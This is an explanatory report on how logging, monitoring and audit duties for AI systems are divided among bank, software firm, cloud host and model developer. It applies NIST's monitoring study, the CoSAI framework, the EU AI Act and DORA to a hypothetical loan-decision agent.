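# Who must keep AI logs, monitoring and evaluation access open across the supply chain

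## The parties in an AI supply chain and the records each one holds

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that build, host, sell, use and test an AI system. Typically, one company trains a model, another runs it on its own computers, a third builds a product around it and a fourth uses the product. Each holds part of the record of what the system did, so anyone investigating why it acted as it did has to collect the parts.

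In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers and traced ties between organisations through more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 distinct actors, or 4,520 after filtering out those that rarely appear. Their map leaves out private deals. They note that one firm often has several roles. For example, a cloud company may also train models and sell applications. The names for the parties below therefore describe roles in a particular transaction.

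### One loan decision

A hypothetical bank in the European Union (the deployer) assesses loan applications with an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and calls other software to carry them out. The bank bought the agent from a software firm (the application provider), which trained no model of its own. The agent sends requests to a model from an AI company (the developer), and a cloud company (the cloud host) runs that model in its data centres. An external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests the model or examines its records, tested the model before its release.

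An applicant asks the bank for a €15,000 loan. A loan officer opens the applicant's file in the software firm's product and starts the agent. The product assembles a prompt from the software firm's standing instructions and the applicant's data, and sends it to the cloud host under the software firm's account. The model, running on the host's machines, writes out its working (the reasoning trace) and requests two tool calls: a query to a credit bureau and a check of salary payments in the bank's systems. The product carries out both and returns the results. The model then outputs a recommendation to refuse the loan, with a short justification. The loan officer accepts the recommendation and the bank writes to the applicant, who complains four months later.

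| Record | Who holds it | Who lacks it, or sees only part |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The software firm, which assembles it, and the cloud host, which receives it | The bank supplies the applicant's data but may never see the software firm's instructions |
| Reasoning trace | The cloud host, on whose machines the model writes it | The software firm may get all of it, a summary or nothing; the bank gets what the product displays |
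| Tool calls | The software firm, whose product carries them out; the cloud host has the model's requests and the results sent back | The credit bureau and the bank each see only the query that reached them |
| Output | The cloud host, the software firm and the bank | The developer, unless the host passes it on |
| Identity records | The bank knows the loan officer, the software firm knows the bank's session, the cloud host knows the software firm's account | No party can connect all three alone |
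| Outcome | The bank | The other companies, unless the bank tells them |

The developer knows the most about the model's weaknesses but may have no records of this loan. The external evaluator has transcripts of its own tests but can see the loan records only if another party gives it access.

To answer the complaint, somebody has to link these log entries from several components into a trace, so that a reader can follow one task from start to end. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) discuss nearly the same case in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, where a bank's agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They point out that even a bank willing to pay for full logging would find the data spread over several actors who do not share it. The industry also lacks a common format for what an agent's trace should contain.

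### Five ways to lose the record

An observability channel is any means of learning what an AI system did or can do. Examples include logs, traces, alerts, incident reports and an evaluator's access to a model. In the loan example, a channel can fail in five ways.

1. Nobody creates the record. The software firm's product stores the agent's recommendation but not the tool calls behind it.
2. The holder does not keep it. The cloud host deletes its request logs after thirty days, and the applicant complains in the fourth month.
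3. A contract closes it. The host still has the prompts but has promised its customers not to show them to anyone else.
4. The holder withholds it, or never reads it. The software firm refuses the bank's request for the tool-call log, or an automatic alert about odd refusals sits unopened in its queue.
5. Someone switches it off. An engineer disables logging during an outage and the agent goes on assessing loans. (Engineers say that a system "fails closed" if it stops work when its monitoring is missing.)

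In practice, these failures overlap. If a contract requires the host to store nothing after serving a request, the records are missing because of the contract. It still helps to distinguish the failures because their remedies differ. A longer retention period doesn't help if the product never wrote the log, and a right to inspect the host's records is of little use after the host has deleted them.

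Some records are missing because they cost too much to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical to retain and process every model call, reasoning step and tool invocation, and they advise firms to log in detail where the stakes are high. They contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on a loan application. By that standard, the bank's agent would be heavily monitored.

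Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that firms also have a legal motive to monitor little. Close monitoring produces evidence against the firm and gives it a duty to intervene, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance when something goes wrong. They conclude that regulated firms will prefer not to know when knowledge would come too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish liability. This argument is based on incentives and doesn't measure how many firms behave that way, but it gives a reason to doubt that firms will keep good logs just because they are useful.

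### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of these difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal specialists, another had 26 specialists from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 participants, including cloud hosts, deployers and outside evaluators. Staff took notes but did not record the workshops, so the study's quotations are near-verbatim. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted excerpts from them, along with participants' remarks, by type of monitoring and type of obstacle.

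Their list of open questions includes "Who is responsible for monitoring?" and the question of who must remedy an incident. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Participants also said third-party evaluations were often one-off events, and they wanted lasting arrangements for continuous testing.

Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier because firms struggle to capture and combine logs from components that run separately. Their evidence is limited to a participant's remark and a handful of papers, and operational monitoring, the category this barrier belongs to, took up a comparatively small share of the workshop discussion. The loan example still supports the claim, since three companies' systems are involved before the loan officer reads anything.

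Pratt and Tanjaya observe, in a paper quoted by Rao and colleagues, that activity logs may contain personal data a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that privacy commitments to enterprise customers may also block sharing. This obstacle is awkward because the customer usually wanted the commitment. The software firm may have chosen its cloud host partly for a promise of confidentiality, and that promise can later prevent the bank from getting the prompt it needs.

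NIST AI 800-4 reports views from participants and the literature. It sets no duties and does not count how often logs are missing. A bank could use it to draw up questions for a supplier but could not cite it as a requirement.

### The accountability horizon

The question of responsibility remains open among people who work on these systems, partly because each party sees so little of the chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of a party's view its accountability horizon in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with. Beyond that, it may not know where data comes from or goes. The bank knows the software firm and may know which cloud host it uses. The cloud host knows the software firm but has no relationship with the applicant.

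Cobbe and colleagues observe that a party that does not know who it will have to answer to may not know what information to keep, about which of its processes, or in what form. Records can therefore be missing even though nobody acted in bad faith. For example, a cloud host may lack the records needed to investigate a refused loan because nobody there had a reason to expect an investigation.

The chain may also differ from one run to the next, since one system's output can trigger a call to another company's service. The full list of companies involved may be known only after the result exists. In the loan example, a discrepancy in the salary data might lead the agent to query an outside employment-verification service that it did not need for the previous applicant. Cobbe and colleagues consider some ways to see more of the chain, such as identity checks on customers and technical monitoring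 for misuse, and judge that these reach only one or two steps along it.

Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on a particular supply chain. Brown (2023) reaches a compatible result in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a rapid literature review written for policymakers and regulators for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Brown notes that many organisations deploying AI need information from further up the chain to meet their legal obligations. They also need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. The horizon makes it harder to get that information and to report those problems.

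### Borrowing from the cloud

Cloud computing companies faced a smaller version of the problem and adopted the shared-responsibility model, which divides duties between host and customer according to how much of the system the host runs. A customer who rents bare computing capacity is responsible for everything above the hardware, including monitoring. If the customer buys a finished application instead, the seller handles the technical layers and the customer remains responsible for its own data and rules of use.

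This works acceptably with two parties. With the loan agent, however, the bank buys a finished application from the software firm, which separately buys a managed model service from the cloud host. The bank has no say over the second purchase.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, has extended the model to longer chains. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved in May, divides a system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Under the framework, each component should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. Other parties may be "responsible", meaning they do the work, or may give support.

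CoSAI asks those who govern AI in an organisation to define whether agents' session logs fall under a retention schedule. In the loan example, these would be the bank's risk or compliance staff. The platform provider must supply adjustable controls over how long logs are kept. Both are sensible, but the software firm is the host's customer, so the controls are in the software firm's account and the bank can adopt a schedule without having any way to apply it.

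CoSAI makes the developer accountable and the application provider responsible for the model's auditability, with the cloud host and the deploying organisation in supporting roles. It assigns usage monitoring to the organisation whose staff use the AI, but this assignment concerns general tools such as ChatGPT used outside formal company applications. It would cover a loan officer who pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot, but it does not establish who monitors the loan agent.

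CoSAI comes closest to the records in the table with its list of what agents should log:

- the agent's identity and session
- tool calls with their parameters
- the reasoning chain, "if available"
- messages between agents
- human overrides
- attempts to cross a boundary

The list names no holder for any of these. A later table puts agent telemetry among the evidence for the application layer. CoSAI names two accountable parties for that layer, the application developer and the agent platform provider, but doesn't say which of them keeps the telemetry. The minimum evidence CoSAI suggests demanding from vendors includes model documentation, test results and security attestations, but no logs of individual decisions.

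CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and governance policy, and tells organisations to write remedies into their agreements at each boundary between layers. Its main promise is an end to finger-pointing after an incident. In its example, a chatbot leaks personal data after an attacker slips instructions into the model's input, and CoSAI names a party for each control that might have failed. But an investigator needs logs from every layer to learn which control did fail, and access to those logs depends on contracts whose terms the framework does not set.

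### Control of the record or responsibility for the outcome

Two competing principles could fill that gap. Under the first, whoever creates or stores a record must preserve it and provide access to it. Under the second, whoever is responsible for the decision must make sure that the records exist, wherever they are, and obtain them.

The argument for assigning duties by control is that only the holder of a log can save it from deletion. Cobbe and colleagues made a related point against the draft of the EU's AI Act. Under the draft, a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended would have taken on training and testing duties it could never fulfil, while the company that controlled production had none. They warned that such customers might pretend to comply. But the holder often can't tell which of its records matter, because of the accountability horizon. A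 company can also escape the duty by storing nothing, unless the law requires it to create the record, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

Reed and colleagues argue that the regulated firm, here the bank, should remain primarily responsible. The bank cannot control every action of the AI, but it governs the service in which the AI acts. Keeping the bank responsible is also practical, because the applicant has one place to complain and the bank knows which documents a credit complaint will depend on.

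Firms may have trouble getting these records from their suppliers. Reed and colleagues accept that a firm could in theory contract for the information it needs, but they expect commercial confidentiality to limit what suppliers share. The firm would also have to know what to ask for. Cobbe and colleagues say that AI services are sold on standard-form contracts, at least to smaller customers. A large bank may be able to negotiate different terms, but the software firm in the middle of the supply chain may not. Brown warns that small businesses selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

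Reed and colleagues, whose research project Microsoft funds, would combine the two principles. The regulated firm would remain primarily responsible, and the other companies would carry responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The goal is sound, but it is vague as a rule about logs, because a cloud host could not use it to decide whether to keep a request for thirty days or two years.

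Both principles require the bank to keep the record of the loan's outcome. They differ on the reasoning trace on the host's machines and the tool-call log at the software firm. The control principle requires the host and the software firm to keep those records whether or not the bank asks, while the outcome principle gives the bank a duty to ask for them.

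## The EU AI Act's log-keeping duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires log-keeping for some AI systems. Its heaviest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that judge whether a person is creditworthy, such as the loan agent. The duties depend on an organisation's role. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the loan example, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

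The Act doesn't define a separate role for the cloud host. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the parties that fall under the Act's general term "operator": providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A host that sold its own loan agent would be a provider, but renting out computers and relaying requests to a model doesn't make it one. The developer is a provider of the model, because the definition of provider extends to general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many different purposes). But the log-keeping duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system.

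Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The log-keeping duties will apply to systems like the loan agent from 2 December 2027.

### From recording to reporting

Article 12 governs the design of high-risk systems. They must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The article does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to them can be detected.

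Article 12 lists minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit systems, so the software firm has to work out which events to log. A product that stored the agent's recommendation but not the tool calls behind it would be hard to defend, because nobody could later tell whether the model had misread the salary data or the credit bureau had sent the wrong file.

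The software firm must also explain the logs to the bank. Article 13 requires instructions for use that describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs, but it does not give the deployer a right to the logs themselves. If the agent records refusals under internal codes, the bank should be able to look up the codes in the instructions.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs that a system generates automatically for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The duty applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 16, the Act's list of provider duties, repeats this condition, as extracted in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, another law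 firm's summary, puts the six-month minimum under Article 12, but that article contains no retention period.

This works in the ordinary version of the loan example. The tool-call log is on the software firm's servers, so the firm must still have it when the applicant complains in the fourth month. The bank must keep any logs the product writes to the bank's own systems. There may be very few of these, because when a loan officer reads the recommendation in a browser, most of the record stays with the software firm. The bank keeps its logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires, so it may have to keep them for longer.

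A company with a retention policy may still be unable to produce its AI logs. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-market companies have such policies but often lack proof that they cover the AI system in question and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. This is a practitioner's observation without figures to support it, but the problem is likely at a bank whose policy predates the agent.

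Under Article 21, the provider must give a competent authority access to the logs on a reasoned request, again only to the extent that the provider controls them. The bank has a looser duty under Article 26(12) to cooperate with authorities. None of these articles gives the applicant access to the logs. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation from the bank of the agent's role in the decision, but the bank will struggle to give a good one without the record.

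The Act also requires information to pass back up the supply chain. Article 26(5) requires the bank to monitor the agent according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the software firm. Article 72 requires the software firm to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on how its product performs after sale. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes Article 72 as linking the two parties' responsibilities.

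A software firm cannot discover that its product misreads the payslips of people with two jobs unless the bank using it passes on the complaints, but Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. A bank also meets its monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial-services law. A software firm that wants monthly data on outcomes should therefore require it in its contract with the bank.

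The duties become stricter when something goes wrong. If the bank has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In lending, the most likely kind of serious incident is a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights. An agent that marked applicants down for their ethnic origin would qualify, though a single badly reasoned refusal normally would not.

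If the bank finds such an incident, it must immediately tell the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Article 73 requires the software firm to report to the authority as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. If the bank can't reach the software firm, the bank must meet these reporting duties itself.

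The software firm must then investigate. Under Article 73, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it informs the authorities first. Its engineers must therefore inform the authorities before rewriting the agent's standing instructions to see whether the refusals stop.

The rule in Article 73 gives evidence only limited protection. It requires notice but doesn't require that the system be left unchanged. It binds the provider of the high-risk system, so on its wording the developer could replace the model version on the host's machines in the same week. Article 73 also doesn't stop a host from routinely deleting logs after thirty days, because that is neither an investigation nor a change to the agent.

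### When only the cloud host has the logs

Suppose the software firm built the agent on a managed service from the cloud host. The agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning all run on the host's machines, and the only logs are in the host's storage. The host deletes them after thirty days, well before the applicant complains.

On a literal reading, nobody has broken the retention rule. Articles 19 and 26(6) don't bind the host, because it is neither provider nor deployer of the loan agent. They do bind the software firm and the bank, but each can answer that the logs were never under its control. Article 12 doesn't obviously help either, because the system technically allowed recording and did record everything, though the logs lasted only thirty days.

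Article 25(4) may not solve this problem, because the written agreement it requires between the provider and its suppliers only has to cover what the provider needs to comply with the Act. If Article 19 imposes no duty on the software firm for logs outside its control, the firm needs nothing from the host to comply with that article. The law itself would then have a gap, and a firm could stay within the rules by arranging never to control its logs.

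The opposing argument starts from duties that apply whether or not the provider controls the logs. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that is deleted before most credit complaints arrive gives little traceability. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, with procedures for record-keeping, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Articles 72 and 73 require the firm to analyse the agent's performance throughout its lifetime and to investigate serious incidents. The firm can't do any of this without information about how the agent is operating, so it needs the host's help, and Article 25(4) requires the two to set out that help in a written agreement. On this view, a software firm that chose a design that gave it no such information would breach the Act by making that choice.

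The Act doesn't define "control", so who has it depends on how the word is read. The host has control if the word means physical custody, but the software firm often has it if the word means the power to decide what happens to a record, because the firm can set the retention period in its account or tell the host to export the logs. Under data-protection law, a company that decides why and how to process personal data remains responsible for the data when another company stores it on its instructions. By analogy, logs that the host stores on the software firm's behalf would be under the firm's control, but records that the host collects for its own purposes, such as screening for abuse, would not.

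The broader reading is more persuasive on whether the record must exist and whether the software firm must be able to access it. It is less persuasive on how long the record must be kept, because Articles 12, 17 and 72 don't specify a period. A six-month period for logs held by the host would have to come from a wide reading of "control" or from the contract. Under either reading, Article 19 doesn't require the host itself to keep logs for six months. The duties don't apply yet, so no authority has had occasion to enforce either reading.

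The software firm can avoid the argument for most records. If prompts, outputs and tool results pass through its own product, as they did in the original example, it can keep its own copy of them, though not of a reasoning trace that it never receives.

### The written agreement with suppliers

The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, rewrote the main part of Article 25(4). That provision covers any third party that supplies an AI system, tools, services, components or processes for use in a high-risk system, and the new wording explicitly adds AI models. The supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

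The article does not mention logs. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that this lack of detail leaves room for arrangements that suit each case, but that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may decline to serve high-risk systems at all. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft is a large cloud host, so it has an interest in how far these duties reach. The concern is still reasonable, since a developer could forbid credit decisions in its terms of use.

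For the loan agent, an agreement that closed the gap would have to settle at least these points:

- which events the host records, and whether they include the reasoning trace
- how long it keeps them (six months or more) and who can change that setting
- how the software firm exports the logs, and how quickly
- a halt to routine deletion once the firm reports an incident
- whether the firm may pass the logs to the bank and to an authority

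The article exempts suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. Volunteers who maintain an open-source logging library therefore have no duty under it to the software firm. The exemption excludes general-purpose models, so the article still covers a developer that publishes one under an open licence. This matters less for logs, because a firm that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers has the logs itself.

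The rules are harder to apply to services that an agent finds for itself, such as the employment-verification service, because the software firm can hardly have signed agreements with them beforehand. Schnurr points out that the operator of a web service may not even know that a high-risk system is using it. Such services are often free to use but seldom open-source, so the exemption doesn't clearly apply. A cautious software firm could restrict the agent to services with which it has a contract, but the agent could then do less.

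Cloud hosting adds another difficulty because the software firm has a contract with the host and may have none with the developer whose model it uses. Schnurr treats the host as an intermediary supplier. The host can promise to share its own logs, but it can pass on information about the model only if its contract with the developer allows it.

Standard wording would help, and Article 25(4) allows the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to develop and recommend voluntary model contract terms for these agreements, but does not require it to do so. The Commission's community of public buyers published model clauses in 2023 and updated them in 2025, but these were written for public bodies buying AI systems, not for software firms buying access to an AI model.

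A small software firm will probably have to accept whatever log terms a large developer offers to all its customers. Cobbe and colleagues' point about standard-form contracts applies here. Under Article 25(4), the firm can now argue that the developer also has to enter into an agreement and can't treat the request as a favour. But the article has no procedure for resolving disagreements, and the developer can present its standard documentation as the state of the art. The Act also obliges developers of general-purpose models to give downstream firms documentation about a model's capabilities and limits, but this documentation contains no record of any applicant's case.

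The 2026 amendments strengthened the software firm's position a little. They added breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of violations punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The new entry refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". It arguably applies to a developer of a general-purpose model, which is a provider. A host that only relays requests is neither, so it may have to sign an agreement yet face no fine under this entry for refusing. The software firm is clearly covered, and could be fined for lacking an agreement that a bigger company would not give it.

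A bank can also become the provider. Schnurr considers this likely when a deployer uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. If the bank used an ordinary office assistant to assess loan applicants, it would take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 19. Under the amended Article 25(2), the assistant's original provider would have to supply technical documentation, known failure modes and targeted technical access, including for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The listed items don't include logs of past requests.

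### Data-protection limits on storage

Loan logs contain a lot of personal data, such as salary payments, credit history and perhaps a divorce the applicant mentioned in a free-text box. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place. Both retention articles also apply unless Union or national law provides otherwise, and they mention data-protection law in particular.

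The appliedAI Institute advises that if another legal requirement applies, such as a recording requirement under the GDPR, the longer of the two periods governs. This is sound when both rules require keeping records, but it doesn't cover a duty to delete them. The exception in Article 26(6) is wide enough for data-protection law to shorten the six-month period as well as extend it.

The GDPR and the AI Act should rarely conflict directly in the first six months, because the GDPR permits processing that a legal obligation requires and the AI Act supplies that obligation. If the applicant asks the bank in the second month to erase her data, the bank can refuse for the logs that it must keep. From the seventh month, the bank needs a further reason to keep them, such as a pending dispute or evidence that credit complaints tend to arrive late. The AI Act's test, a period "appropriate to the intended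 purpose", supports longer storage for lending, where a borrower may learn of a mistake only when she applies elsewhere, but it doesn't support keeping everything indefinitely in case it proves useful.

The cloud host has a weaker basis for keeping the logs. If Articles 19 and 26(6) don't bind it, it can't cite them as its reason for storing applicants' data and has to rely on the software firm's instructions or a purpose of its own. A cautious host with neither will delete the logs early, so doubt about who controls them may lead to earlier deletion. A written instruction from the software firm to keep the logs for six months would give the host a reason to store them and make early deletion less likely.

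Firms can also put less in the log. The software firm could replace the applicant's name with a case number and keep the key in a separate system. The entries would still be personal data, but a leak would do less harm and an investigator could still follow the case.

### Dates, standards and guidance

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as credit scoring. For AI systems that are high-risk because of EU product-safety law, such as those in medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

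The postponement covers Articles 12, 13, 19, 21, 25 and 26. Articles 72 and 73, which set the monitoring and incident duties, belong to a different chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But lawmakers also postponed the rules in Article 6 that classify a system as high-risk. The sensible reading is that the monitoring and incident duties cover no systems until those rules start.

Lawmakers' reasons for the delay included late technical standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had a draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in circulation in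 2025, but a draft carries no such presumption. The software firm would need to check the Official Journal for a logging standard's reference before relying on that standard.

The Commission must also issue guidance. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on reporting serious incidents, and the Commission published a draft for consultation that September. Article 96 requires guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the list but set no date for the guidelines. Article 19 isn't on the list, though guidelines on Article 26 would almost certainly have to explain what "control" means. Guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves the software firm three months to use it.

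Some systems will stay outside these duties after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the lawmakers explain that once one unit has been lawfully sold by that date, further units of the same type and model can be sold without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a private bank's loan agent has no such deadline.

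The software firm could therefore sell the loan agent in 2027 and have no duty to keep six months of logs in 2028. A new underlying model might count as a significant change, but the Act doesn't settle this, and developers retire old models often enough that the question will come up. Until it is resolved, a bank that buys an agent before December 2027 and wants its logs will have to get them by contract.

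## The audit rights EU banks must obtain from their technology suppliers

EU financial law already sets some of the terms in contracts between banks and their technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), has applied since January 2025 and is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails or is attacked. It follows the outcome principle, which puts the duty on the bank. Under Article 28, a bank that buys in technology remains "fully responsible" for complying with financial law, and Article 30 lists the terms it must obtain from the supplier in writing.

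### The terms in Article 30

Article 30 requires some terms in every contract for technology services. It requires others when the service supports a "critical or important function", broadly one whose failure would materially damage the bank's finances, services or compliance with financial law.

| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A description of the service and its service levels | Precise targets that let the bank monitor the service |
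| Problems | Help with a technology incident, free or at a price fixed in advance | Notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Access | Return of the bank's data if the supplier fails or the contract ends | Access, inspection and audit by the bank and its supervisor |
| Authorities | Full cooperation with the bank's supervisors | Full cooperation during on-site inspections and audits |
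| Subcontracting and location | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical services, and where it processes and stores data | The detailed rules on subcontractors described below |
| Ending the contract | Termination rights and notice periods | A transition period in which the supplier keeps the service going |

Since the audit right is only in the right-hand column, whether DORA requires it depends on how the bank classifies the loan agent. The bank makes that assessment itself before it signs, and it must tell its supervisor about planned contracts for critical functions. An agent that handled most of a bank's consumer lending would be hard to classify as unimportant. A trial on a few hundred applications might not count as critical or important, and the bank would then have to negotiate for an audit right itself.

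For critical functions, the contract must give the bank, any third party it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". No other contract or policy may impede the effective use of these rights, so a software firm can't cite a confidentiality clause in its standard terms to refuse a bank's request to see the tool-call log.

If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. A cloud host that serves many customers from the same machines can nearly always argue that an inspection would affect them. The right to take copies on site is also limited to documents "critical to the operations" of the supplier. The log of one refused loan may not meet that test, so a careful bank would add an explicit right to export logs.

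Suppliers may also have legal duties of secrecy. Someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, described the phrase "unrestricted rights of access" as "very troublesome" and suggested that it contradicts a law on communications services. The concern has some merit, because Article 30 overrides contracts and policies but doesn't mention conflicting legislation.

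### Pooled audits and certificates

A large cloud host would struggle to admit auditors from every bank it serves, and few banks employ anyone who could examine the systems that run a large model. Article 28 therefore lets a bank use a pool of auditors, but the bank must check their skills when the service is technically complex.

A separate regulation on banks' contract policies, (EU) 2024/1773, requires contracts for critical functions to include rights to information and inspection (Advisera, *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*). It also allows pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier commission a joint audit. Banks may use certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides, but may not rely on these alone over time.

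A certificate typically records an outside auditor's opinion that a supplier's controls met a standard. It might confirm that the cloud host restricts access to its request logs and deletes them on schedule. A host that deletes all the logs after thirty days could pass, and the bank could not learn from the certificate why the agent refused the applicant.

Pooled audits have the advantage that the banks choose the questions, so they can ask how long the host keeps logs or whether an engineer can turn logging off. But these audits tend to cover what the participants have in common. Twenty banks may all want to know whether the host can recover from an outage, while only one needs the prompt behind a particular refusal. Banks must also set the frequency and subject areas of their audits in advance, so an audit is a slow way to answer a complaint.

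The smallest financial firms can end up with weaker audit rights. DORA allows a microenterprise to agree to delegate its audit rights to an independent third party appointed by the supplier.

### Down the chain to the host and the developer

The bank's audit right would be of little use if it covered only the software firm, because that firm needs the cloud host to run the loan agent. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) extends the right to subcontractors that support critical or important functions. Its opening recital acknowledges that banks have limited ability to get information from them.

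Before signing, the bank must decide whether the software firm may subcontract at all. It may go ahead only if it has assessed that several conditions hold:

- the software firm can identify the relevant subcontractors and tell the bank who they are
- its contracts with them let the bank meet the bank's own legal duties
- each subcontractor grants the bank and its supervisor the same contractual access and inspection rights as the software firm does

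The bank must also look for obstacles to using those rights. The main contract must then specify that subcontractors will grant the same rights of access, inspection and audit that Article 30 requires.

The cloud host almost certainly falls under these rules if the agent is critical, because the agent can't work without the model the host runs. But the rules apply to the host indirectly, through the software firm, which promises the bank that the host will open its systems and must then get the host to agree.

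Whether the developer counts as a subcontractor depends on how it supplies the model. If the software firm sends requests straight to the developer's service, the developer is a subcontractor like any other. In the loan example, the host runs the model on its own machines, so a developer that only licensed the model to the host could argue that it provides no continuing service to the bank. The Commission tells banks to concentrate on subcontractors whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service, and the agent would keep working for some time if such a developer shut down. The argument is weaker if the developer also screens requests for abuse or maintains part of the running system.

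The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, included an article on monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors in their draft. The Commission removed it because it considered that DORA gave the authorities no mandate for it. The authorities accepted the Commission's amendments, according to Bird & Bird's *Final RTS on Subcontracting under DORA has been published*. A recital in the final regulation still calls it essential for banks to identify the whole chain.

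If the host refuses to grant audit rights during contract negotiations, the bank can't lawfully use the agent for a critical function on those terms. The software firm has to find another host, run a model itself or lose the sale. A refusal after signing is harder to deal with. The bank must have a right to terminate for a significant breach, or when the arrangement prevents its supervisor from supervising it effectively. The bank also needs an exit plan that avoids disrupting its business.

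DORA sets no fine for a host that refuses a bank's audit request. The bank bears the regulatory risk, and its main threat is to leave the host, which takes months and doesn't recover a deleted log.

The software firm must notify the bank of any material change in its subcontracting and wait until the bank approves the change or the notice period ends without an objection. An agent that finds an outside service while processing a loan application can't wait that long, so the software firm would have to block the agent from using any such service that counted as a subcontractor for a material part of the lending function.

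### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Under DORA, EU authorities also supervise the most important suppliers directly. To choose these suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities collected the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, assessed which suppliers the sector depended on and heard those suppliers' objections. The criteria include the importance of the financial firms that use the supplier, how hard it would be to replace, and firms' reliance on it through subcontractors.

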